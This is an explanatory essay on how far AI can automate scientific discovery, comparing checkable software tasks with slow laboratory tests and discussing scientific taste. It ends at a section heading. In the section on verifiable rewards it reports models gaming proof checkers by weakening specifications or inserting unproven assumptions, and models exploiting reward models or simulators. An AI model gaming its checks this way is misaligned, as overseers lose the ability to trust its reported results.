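# Can AI automate scientific discovery? Verification, scientific taste and the comparison with software

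## What it means to automate science, and how AI learns from checkable results

Automating science means using machines to do work that scientists would otherwise do themselves. Much of this automation is old and taken for granted. Weather stations take readings without an observer, and statistical software long ago replaced hand calculations. The newer aim is to build an AI scientist, a system that carries out several steps of research itself, such as proposing a hypothesis, planning a test and analysing the result.

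People who ask how far AI can automate science usually compare science with software, because AI has taken over so much of programming. It has taken over less of laboratory science. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, scientists published about 80,000 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, but experiments had confirmed only a few discoveries made by AI. One explanation is that a computer can check a program in seconds, while most scientific claims take far longer to check. Another is that science depends on scientific taste, the ability to judge which questions and hypotheses are worth pursuing before testing them.

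### The steps of research

A piece of research has roughly six steps. A yeast biologist, for example, first chooses a question, such as which gene codes for a certain enzyme. She hypothesizes that one particular gene is responsible. She then designs a test, such as deleting the gene and seeing whether the cells stop growing unless she feeds them what the enzyme would have produced. She runs the test, then interprets the growth curves, which may be noisy or have a cause other than the deleted gene. Finally, she has to persuade other people by getting a paper past reviewers and perhaps by having a second laboratory repeat the work.

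Machines have got much further with some of these steps than with others. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, trace the differences to the inputs a step needs, the amount of computation, the hardware, and whether anyone can state the goal precisely. Choosing a question is hard to automate because the inputs include colleagues' opinions, the news and funding announcements. Proposing hypotheses has gone well where large databases exist, and machine learning has proposed over 2.2 million new materials. Software can also pick the most informative experiment, but only from a list that people wrote beforehand, and in some simulations picking at random did better.

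How easily a test can be automated depends on the hardware it needs. Psychologists can run an experiment online without anyone in the room, but automating invasive brain recordings would require very advanced robotics. Automatic data collection sometimes improves the science too. In studies of newborn chicks, it prevented the experimenters' expectations from influencing the measurements, and earlier evidence that chicks learn statistical patterns did not hold up. Software can do much of the interpretation if someone has chosen the statistical model in advance, but choosing between rival models can come down to personal preference.

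"Automating science" can mean automating very different amounts of the work. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) sorts systems into six levels by how much people still do.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | Everything else |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing a data set | Set the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
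| 2 | Several linked tasks, perhaps including hypotheses | Select, approve and carry information between steps |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4 | Runs a research programme in a broad field, including its own subsidiary questions | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
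| 5 | Finds important problems, invents concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery itself |

King judges that no existing system matches a first-rate human scientist in breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy. The scale measures only human involvement, so a level 5 system may produce rubbish while a level 3 system makes an important discovery. The same level can also mean different things on different authors' scales. An earlier essay with a similar scale, OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, puts laboratory robots that choose their own experiments at level 4, whereas King's definitions would seem to put many of them at level 3. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades systems by who has the authority to accept a result, so software that goes all the way from an idea to a finished paper is still at level 2 if people make that decision.

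Whether level 5 is desirable is a separate question. Musslick and colleagues argue for keeping people involved because a good research question depends partly on what society needs. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) also expect people to keep framing the problems and taking responsibility for the results.

Attempts to automate science go back sixty years. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group built in the 1960s and 1970s, worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data about as well as an expert. BACON, a later program, fitted equations to data and rediscovered known laws. The robot scientist Adam, described in 2009, represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran them with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. It identified genes for enzymes that biologists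 knew were in yeast but had not matched to genes. King, who helped to build Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), who had no part in the project, give it the same credit in *Autonomous Research Agents*. AlphaFold 2, from 2021, predicts the shape of a protein from its amino-acid sequence, and its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures. But people pose the problem, and unlike Adam, AlphaFold neither tests its predictions nor uses them to revise a theory.

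### Language models, agents and a small coding example

Most current AI scientists are built on language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. To write, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats.

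An agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools, such as a search engine or a terminal for running code. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. Ding and colleagues call a system an autonomous research agent if it selects the next action within a stage of research, but not if a person gives it a new instruction for every step.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly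 $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Predicting text teaches a model what code looks like. To teach it to write code that works, developers use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts, an automatic verifier marks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those the verifier accepts. A verifier is any procedure that determines whether a proposed answer is right, in this case a handful of tests.

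Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the median of a list of numbers. A programmer supplies three tests. For the list 3, 1, 2 the answer should be 2. For the single number 5 it should be 5. For 4, 1, 3, 2, which has no middle number, it should be 2.5, the average of the middle two. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The model writes eight programs. They differ, because each is a fresh draw from the model's probabilities. (Eight is also the number in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), an experiment with a model of seven billion weights.)
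2. A computer runs each program on the tests. Say two pass all three, five sort the list correctly but always return a single item from the middle, and so fail the last test, and one crashes.
3. Each program gets a score: 1 if it passes everything, 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, does this in a few lines of code that also give 0 to any program still running after three seconds.
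4. The training software compares each score with the group. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Subtracting the one and dividing by the other gives +1.73 for the two good programs and −0.58 for the six bad ones. The software then shifts the weights slightly, so that the text of the good programs becomes more probable and the text of the bad ones less.

Real training repeats this over a great many problems. It usually includes a brake as well. In the formula that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, training maximises

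expected verifier score − β × KL(new model ‖ original model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the original's, and β sets how much that drift costs.

If all eight programs in the example fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This usually happens on hard problems. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, addressed this by giving partial credit. Their verifier checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input, and they scored each attempt by the share of the proof's obligations it met. On programs held back from training, 71.0% of solutions were verified with a pass-or-fail score and 93.5% with the graded score, with the other settings the same.

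Bad tests do more damage than hard problems. Without the third test above, seven of the eight programs score 1, though five of those seven are wrong, and training then makes wrong programs more likely. A stronger verifier reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Ma and colleagues describe models that weaken the specification until it is trivially true, or insert an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. They had to add an audit that scores such attempts below a genuine partial proof. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from tests and symbolic checkers as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy" (the model in training), which overstates the case given what the audit had to catch.

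Some tasks have no tests. Even in programming, tests may be missing or unreliable when the task involves a whole codebase, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) notes. Developers can then train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer, and use its prediction as the score. But a reward model only approximates correctness, and a model trained on its scores for long enough drifts towards wrong answers that score well.

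Learning from checkable results may have sped up AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the growth of its index of model capabilities to April 2024. Around that time, the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Other things also changed in those years, however, and may have contributed.

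### Using a verifier to search

A verifier can also be used without changing the model's weights. The model writes many candidate answers to a hard problem, and the user keeps one that the verifier accepts. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then n attempts contain at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the median program, where p is one in four, eight attempts give a 90% chance. If p is one in a hundred, a hundred attempts still give a 63% chance. A model that is nearly always wrong can therefore solve a problem, provided that the verifier reliably identifies a right answer.

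FunSearch, which Ding and colleagues count among the field's best-audited successes, works on this principle. A language model proposes programs, an evaluator runs them, and the search has found new mathematical results. AlphaEvolve ranks its evolving programs by tests written for the task. Anthropic tests every model it releases on a search of this kind. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing it, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

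Search needs a verifier for the problem at hand and must be run again for each new problem, whereas training needs verifiers only for the practice problems. Some evidence suggests that the model can then apply what it learned to other work. The models that Ma and colleagues trained also improved on programs in Rust, even though their training included neither that language nor its verifier. Transfer to a question in cell biology would be a much larger step.

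### New to the model, new to the literature, important

The median program passes its tests, which measure only correctness, but nobody would publish it because a discovery also has to be new. BACON's laws were new to the program, in the sense that nobody had written them into it, but astronomers had known Kepler's laws for more than three centuries. BACON also had an easier task than Kepler because, as the OECD essay notes, its data were in effect already cleaned up. Musslick and colleagues find that most automated discovery of scientific models is still rediscovery of this sort. With language models, it is harder even to establish that a result is new to the model, because the training text includes much of the scientific literature and a model that produces the right equation may be remembering it. Stanford HAI lists LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 test problems that researchers built to distinguish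 discovery from recall.

A result is new to the literature if no one has published it. Such results can lie surprisingly close to published ones. In 1986 Don Swanson put together separate bodies of work on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and arrived at a link between fish oil and the syndrome that no paper had made. Establishing this kind of novelty takes a proper search, and developers of AI scientists often report none. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code and only 38% with any account of how the developers had checked for novelty. (The second figure is the softer one, since the people coding the papers agreed less often about novelty than about code.)

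Importance is different from novelty, and no one can write a few tests for it. Adam's findings about yeast enzymes were new to the literature but mattered mainly to people who study yeast. According to the OECD essay, there are no universally accepted criteria for the originality or relevance of a discovery, and even Nobel Prizes involve bias and subjectivity.

### How far software has gone

As of late 2026, the best-documented case of automated software work is at Anthropic, though most of the figures are the company's own. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research is less automated. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*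 (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the share was under 1% in February, that none of the work measured in August was fully autonomous, and that Claude itself did the rating. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, also assessed Anthropic's progress, and its staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers cannot retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence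 that METR found most informative, as disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Human attention is now scarce at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

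## The argument that AI advances where answers are cheap to check

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs a verifier that can score a very large number of attempts. If this kind of training drives much of the recent progress in AI, models should improve fastest at tasks that have such a verifier. Jason Wei generalized this expectation in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and the general claim is also called the verifier's rule.

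Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the difference in effort between solving a problem and checking a solution. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, while an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Wei thinks many scientific hypotheses also take longer to test than to propose. For example, it would take years to find out whether eating only bison and broccoli benefits a general population.

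The rule holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: the verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
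- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the verifier can rank solutions, and doesn't only pass or fail them.

Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. This problem meets all five conditions, and Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of that sort within a few years.

Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability*, a short post from the same year, that older software automated what people could specify as a list of instructions, whereas AI automates what people can verify, because a model can practise it. For a model to practise a task, the task must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Otherwise, the model has to rely on imitating human examples or on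 what it learned elsewhere carrying over, and Karpathy has little faith in either.

### A unit test, a cell assay and a clinical trial

The conditions are easier to judge for specific tests. A unit test is a small program that checks whether one piece of code returns the right output. In a cell assay, a biologist adds a drug to cells growing in the wells of a plastic plate and later measures how many are alive. In a clinical trial, doctors give a treatment to some patients but not others, then compare the outcomes.

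| Condition | Unit test | Cell assay | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, for the behaviour it covers | Mostly, though laboratories measure survival in different ways | Yes for deaths, less so for pain or quality of life |
| Speed | Seconds or less | Days to weeks | Usually years |
| Scale | Thousands of machines at once | Hundreds of wells per plate | Poor, since every treatment needs its own patients |
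| Low noise | Same verdict every time, but the test may be incomplete or too strict | Noisy, so it needs repeats | Very noisy for one patient, so it needs hundreds or thousands |
| Continuous reward | Share of tests passed | Yes, such as the dose that halves growth | Yes, but only as an average over many patients |
| Resettable | Exactly | Nearly, with fresh cells from the same frozen stock | No |
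| Efficient | Millions of attempts a day | Dozens a day per plate | A few treatments in several years |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes, if software counts the cells | Partly, since doctors must assess the patients |

The cell assay does better than the unit test on continuous reward, and it can produce a score without a person. Its weaknesses are time, volume and noise. The clinical trial does badly on almost every criterion, and it comes at the end of a long process. *Optimization of cell viability assays to improve replicability and reproducibility* (2020) reports that going from finding a drug target to an approved cancer drug can take more than a decade, and that each approved drug costs about $3 billion. Trials account for only part of that time and cost.

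### Attempts per day

Suppose a software test takes 10 seconds and a company runs it around the clock on 1,000 machines. It completes 8.64 million tests a day. A cell assay might take two weeks on a plate with 384 wells, each testing one candidate drug. That averages about 27 results a day, so the software company gets about 315,000 times as many.

Much of that ratio comes from comparing a thousand machines with a single plate. A thousand plates would deliver about 27,000 results a day, which cuts the ratio to 315. But extra plates don't shorten the two-week assay, and a model that learns by trial and error has to see the results of one round before it can improve on them in the next. It could in principle go through 8,640 rounds a day with the software test, compared with 26 a year with the assay.

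The figure of 27 also assumes that one well is enough to judge a drug, which it rarely is. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019), five American research centres measured how one line of breast cells responded to eight drugs. All five had identical samples of cells and drugs and the same written protocol, but their first estimates of a drug's potency differed by up to 200-fold.

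To find out how precise a single centre could be, one of them tested a drug in three wells at each dose and did the whole thing on three separate occasions. Nine measurements in place of one would bring the 27 candidates a day down to three. The centre also used eight doses, because a potency estimate needs a curve, so each drug took 72 wells. At that rate the two-week plate gets through 16 drugs in six weeks, or about one every two and a half days. (Real drug assays often last about three days, in which case the same 16 drugs would take at least nine.)

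Repeats are necessary because each measurement is the true effect plus some error. If the errors are independent and have a typical size of σ, the average of n measurements has a typical error of σ/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many wells, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

A laboratory that skips repeat measurements mostly finds drugs that don't work. If 4 of the 384 candidates on a plate are effective and a single measurement wrongly flags 5% of the other 380, the plate yields 19 false hits and at most 4 real ones. Telling them apart takes another two weeks. Such an assay is also a poor verifier for a search, because when most of the candidates it accepts are ineffective, testing more of them mainly produces more false hits.

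Repeating a test within one centre neither exposes nor reduces errors that are the same in every well. One of the five centres had measured a chemical that cells use for energy instead of counting the cells, and for some drugs the two methods give very different results. Image software had also counted dead cells as living ones. Once the centres had found the main causes of error, they repeated the measurements, and for 90% of the potency estimates the standard error was within about 2.5-fold. People can therefore turn a noisy test into a fairly good verifier, but here that took a research project across five centres, for one cell line and eight drugs.

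### AlphaFold and the stock of known answers

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can check any number of programs. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, benefited from the same kind of preparation on a much larger scale.

Finding the shape of one protein by experiment can take months or years, so checking predictions with new experiments would fail the speed condition. Google DeepMind could instead train AlphaFold 2 on shapes that biologists had been depositing in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. The archive held well over 100,000 shapes by the time of training, and a computer could compare a predicted shape with the real one almost instantly. A contest called CASP also provided an independent test. Every two years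 since 1994, its organisers have asked research groups to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published.

AlphaFold learned directly from known protein shapes rather than by trial and reward, but it still relied on checkable examples. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes two cases. In the first, people can check the very problem they want to solve, as with the hexagons. In the second, they can't, so they train a model on similar problems with known answers and hope it does well on the new one. Protein shapes fall into the second case. Checking a prediction for a new protein takes an experiment, but biologists can rely on AlphaFold's record on the old ones and on the confidence score it attaches to each part of a prediction.

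AlphaFold is an exception to the generalisation that biology is slow to check, but it still fits Wei's rule. Experimenters had done the checking over half a century, before anyone knew that a neural network would learn from it. Few other questions in biology have an archive like this. Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026), in *BioAlchemy*, tried to build a substitute by extracting more than 345,000 biology problems from published papers. An eight-billion-weight model trained on such problems improved by about 9% on biology benchmarks. That is useful, but the answers to those problems were already in the literature, and such an archive can't be used to check an answer that nobody has found yet.

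### Cheap conjectures and slow refutations

Wei and Karpathy discuss what AI can learn to do, while Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) examines what happens to science once AI can produce hypotheses in bulk. The essay draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. Its title comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by conjectures and refutations, meaning that scientists make bold guesses and then try to prove them wrong.

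According to this argument, agents can produce many conjectures with fairly little effort, because a model can read a field's literature and propose, criticise and rank explanations without waiting for anything physical. Agents are also good at searching a huge number of possibilities for a promising candidate, such as a catalyst. But refuting a conjecture still mostly depends on physical work and institutions. A chemist has to make the catalyst and measure it, and a cell line needs time to grow, even in a robotic laboratory. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need. If the supply of hypotheses rises and the capacity to test them doesn't, the result is a validation bottleneck, in which untested hypotheses pile up. Google DeepMind exempts mathematics and computer science from this bottleneck, because a computer can often do the checking in those fields.

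Suppose a laboratory can test 27 candidates a day, and agents raise the supply from 30 a day to 3,000. The laboratory can still test only 27, so the extra 2,970 help only if some are better than the original 30 and someone can identify them before testing.

Cory-Wright, who works on optimisation at Imperial College London, reaches the same conclusion from outside the AI industry in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*. Cory-Wright adds peer review to the list of things that can't expand as fast as the supply of ideas, and doubts that any one method of verification will serve every field. Mulvany (2026), who works on academic publishing systems, looks at what happens after a mistake in *So, science and software are actually not all that similar*. Tests can often catch faulty code, and the programmer can remove it the same day, but a faulty paper stays in the literature until someone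 does the hard work of replicating it, and even a retraction spreads slowly to the papers that cite it. Mulvany expects the scientific record to become less coherent for a while, and later models to be trained on its errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds a similar idea into an economic model, in which a task is worth automating only if a machine does it more cheaply than a person and a person can afford to verify the result.

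None of these authors measures the bottleneck. Google DeepMind also has an interest in arguing that it exists, because the company makes the agents that produce the conjectures and the essay asks governments to pay for more testing.

The bottleneck argument is also slightly at odds with Wei's rule. If AI learns best where answers are easy to check, it should be rather poor at proposing hypotheses in cell biology, and laboratories would lose little by ignoring most of its proposals. The validation bottleneck causes a serious loss only if many of the untested hypotheses are good. Both arguments could be right if AI produces many hypotheses of middling quality, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

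### How far the reasoning goes without data

Part of this argument follows from the length of the test alone. If an assay takes two weeks, neither an AI nor a graduate student can learn from more than 26 successive rounds of it in a year.

But the arithmetic doesn't show how many rounds a learner needs. Biologists become good at their work after far fewer than 8.64 million experiments, because they bring a lot of knowledge to each one. An AI that did the same could manage with 26 rounds. Wei uses the word "proportional", but nobody has a scale on which a cell assay is, say, a thousandth as verifiable as a unit test, so the rule can't predict how far biology should lag.

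Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. Wei also notes that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions would have trouble becoming popular. That leaves few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the ones AI has solved.

Code and mathematics differ from laboratory science in other ways too. Google DeepMind mentions both automatic checks and the enormous amount of code available for training, and either could explain why agents write code so well. Hsu and colleagues found that the biology questions in current training sets poorly match the topics biologists now study, which might hold models back even if every question had a perfect verifier. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases in which only one factor varies.

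### Passing the tests and being useful

One objection comes from software, supposedly a field where answers are easy to check. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real problems in open-source projects and automatic tests check whether the fixes work. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told who had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had actually merged.

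Some of the rejected fixes were merely untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the code or didn't solve the problem. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes tests that reject correct solutions because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change.

METR is cautious about drawing conclusions from this result. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally get feedback and revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The result also roughly fits Wei's rule, since it is much harder to score automatically whether code is readable than whether it works.

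Still, the study weakens the contrast between software, which a computer can check, and science, which it can't. Tests capture only part of what makes code good, yet Claude came to write most of the code at Anthropic. Partial checks were evidently enough when people reviewed what the tests missed. If the same holds in science, a fast assay that captures part of what makes a drug good might also be enough to make AI very useful.

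### Transfer from checkable tasks to others

A more damaging objection is that a model may not need a verifier for the task at hand, because learning to reason carefully about mathematics and code may help it reason better about everything else.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of a small model, with four billion weights, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. They trained one copy on mathematics with an automatic verifier, and another on open-ended conversation with a reward model, which scores responses without being given a correct answer.

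| | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training with a verifier also improved the model's conversation, but only about half as much as training with the reward model did. More of it didn't seem to help, since a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored 30.3%. The transfer in the other direction is more surprising, because a model that had never been trained with a verifier became almost as good at mathematics as one that had. *G3PO* (2026) likewise found that neither a verifier nor a learned reward was consistently better on mathematics benchmarks.

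This counts against a strong version of Wei's rule, in which AI can't get good at a task without an objective check. However, conversation is an easy case for a reward model, because people can tell whether an answer is clear and helpful by reading it, and so can supply plenty of judgements to learn from. They can't tell whether a drug works just by reading about it.

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) comes closer to science, with 27 kinds of simulated investigation. The agent chooses experiments within a budget and then commits to an answer, which a program checks against the hidden correct answer. Training raised the success rate of a model with nine billion weights from 9.0% to 14.8% on the kinds of investigation it had practised, and modestly on kinds it hadn't. In a separate study of simulated laboratory work, success on new cases of a practised kind of task rose from 22.1% to 72.1%.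 A model can evidently learn to choose experiments if someone knows the right answer. But the larger gain came within one kind of task, and many of the investigations in *Openhagen Worlds* are puzzles, such as finding a counterfeit coin, that need no knowledge of chemistry or biology.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was gradual and spread over many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves quickly on tasks that are easy to check and not at all on others. However, the result doesn't show that the skill came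 from mathematics and code, because the developers were also using more data and better reward models.

### Simulators and learned judges in place of slow tests

If the real test is slow, developers can train a model on a fast approximation of it. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, trained a language model to answer questions such as whether two genes were likely to be active together. They marked its answers without new experiments, using predictions from models of cell behaviour that other researchers had trained on existing laboratory data. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* reports that the resulting system beat several ordinary language models at labelling cells and predicting how they respond to interference.

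Biohub also warns that training on such "soft" outcomes can produce an inaccurate model. The language model learns the cell model's mistakes along with its knowledge, and may exploit them, as happens with reward models. Simulators are most reliable where scientists already know the governing laws, as in much of mechanics and optics. Scientists know far less about cell biology, which is largely why they do experiments. A simulator can therefore give a model useful practice and help researchers choose which drug to test first, but they still have to test the drug.

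### Grindability

AI has been slow to learn some tasks that are easy to check. Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of using a computer to shop or book things online in *Grant Sanderson*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. Anyone can check whether a package is on its way, but the task lacks what Patel calls "grindability", because Amazon will block a model that tries to practise the same checkout a thousand times in parallel. Building copies of every website for models to practise on is possible but laborious.

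A software developer can copy a project into hundreds of identical containers and have a model try to add the same feature in each. Because every attempt starts from the same point, comparing successes with failures shows which choices mattered. A day of stock trading can't be repeated under the same conditions, so it is harder to tell whether a trader who made money was skilled or lucky. Patel calls this explanation a naive theory from someone outside the AI laboratories. Sanderson found it plausible, but added that proof-checking software could let a model explore mathematics for years without supervision.

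Karpathy largely anticipates the objection in his post, since an online checkout is rewardable but neither resettable nor efficient. Patel's example shows that a task can have the first property without the other two. Online shopping requires no lab work and its outcome is easy to check, yet progress has still been slow, so being able to check one attempt easily is not enough. Biology has the same difficulty in a milder form. Cells from one frozen stock give a nearly fresh start, but Niepel and colleagues found that how cells grow can depend on the batch of plastic plates.

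### Whether verifiability only sets the order

According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy argued in an April 2026 talk that AI will eventually be able to automate everything, and that verifiability mainly determines what comes first. If he is right, the difficulty of checking answers in biology would delay its automation relative to coding but not prevent it.

Defenders of the argument can accept this without weakening their case much, because the length of the wait matters to patients and to people funding laboratories. The wait depends partly on how quickly people can create ways to check answers in a slow field. The Protein Data Bank took five decades to build, while a programmer can write a set of tests in an afternoon.

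AI could also advance sooner in a field without faster tests. Repeated trial and error is an inefficient way to learn, and a model that chose its experiments well would need fewer of them. Choosing well matters a great deal when the model gets only 26 rounds a year.

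## The argument that science depends on judgement about what to test

A laboratory that can test only a few hypotheses has to decide which ones. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks this judgement separates great scientists from good ones. In IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), the transcript of a public conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, he describes scientific taste as a mixture of intuition and creativity that is probably the hardest thing in science for a machine to mimic. If so, faster tests would not be enough to automate research, because someone would still have to decide what to test unless the laboratory could test everything.

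### The parts of scientific taste

A yeast biologist who wants to know which gene codes for an enzyme needs at least three kinds of judgement, and may be good at one but bad at another.

She has to choose a problem. She could have asked why yeast cells age, which matters to more people, but she might have spent twenty years on it without finding an answer. Choosing well means weighing how important an answer would be against how likely she is to find one.

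She also has to predict which hypotheses are true. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and she would like to delete the right one early. This kind of judgement is the easiest to score because the test eventually shows whether she was right. Most experiments on AI's scientific taste measure this kind.

Finally, she has to know when to persist. Suppose she deletes the gene and the cells grow anyway. She may have picked the wrong gene, or a second gene may make a similar enzyme and compensate for the loss. She could give up on a true hypothesis too early or waste years on a false one.

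Choosing a problem also involves values. In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Tan (2025) treats science as the allocation of scarce time, attention and money. Tan argues that people can't hand these decisions to a machine, because importance depends on human priorities and nobody can hold a machine accountable for its choices. Tan's group runs a website where scientists rate research ideas, so it has a stake in people continuing to choose. The argument is about who should choose, so an AI could still be better than people at predicting which hypotheses are true.

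### How much a better hit rate is worth

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses a year. Its tests have 80% power, which means that they detect 80% of the true hypotheses, and a 5% false positive rate, which means that they wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. If h is the hit rate, the share of positive results that are true is

0.8h ÷ (0.8h + 0.05(1 − h)).

The table compares a laboratory whose hit rate is 1% with one whose hit rate is 10%. The last three rows show what happens if each laboratory retests its positive results.

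| | 1% hit rate | 10% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses among the 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| True hypotheses that test positive | 8 | 80 |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 49.5 | 45 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 14% | 64% |
| True hypotheses that test positive twice | 6.4 | 64 |
| False hypotheses that test positive twice | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Share of these that are true | 72% | 97% |

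At a 1% hit rate, most of what the laboratory finds is false. Retesting is an easy remedy, since about 58 extra tests raise the share of findings that are true from 14% to 72%, provided the errors in the two rounds are independent. But retesting can't recover discoveries the laboratory never looked for, so the laboratory ends the year with about 6 true findings, compared with 64 at the other laboratory. Once laboratories retest their results, bad taste mainly reduces the number of true findings and has less effect on their reliability.

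The laboratory with the lower hit rate could catch up by running ten times as many tests. A software company might well do that, but a company running clinical trials rarely could, so a better hit rate is very valuable to it.

However, good taste requires more than a high hit rate, since a laboratory could reach 99% by testing only what everybody already believes. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) discusses Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much a result changes someone's beliefs. Confirming a hypothesis that had a 99% chance of being true gives about 0.01 bits of surprise, compared with 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%. But this measure leaves out importance. The exact number of hairs on a mouse would score highly because nobody could have guessed it, even though nobody needs to know it.

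### Copernicus, Neptune and Prout

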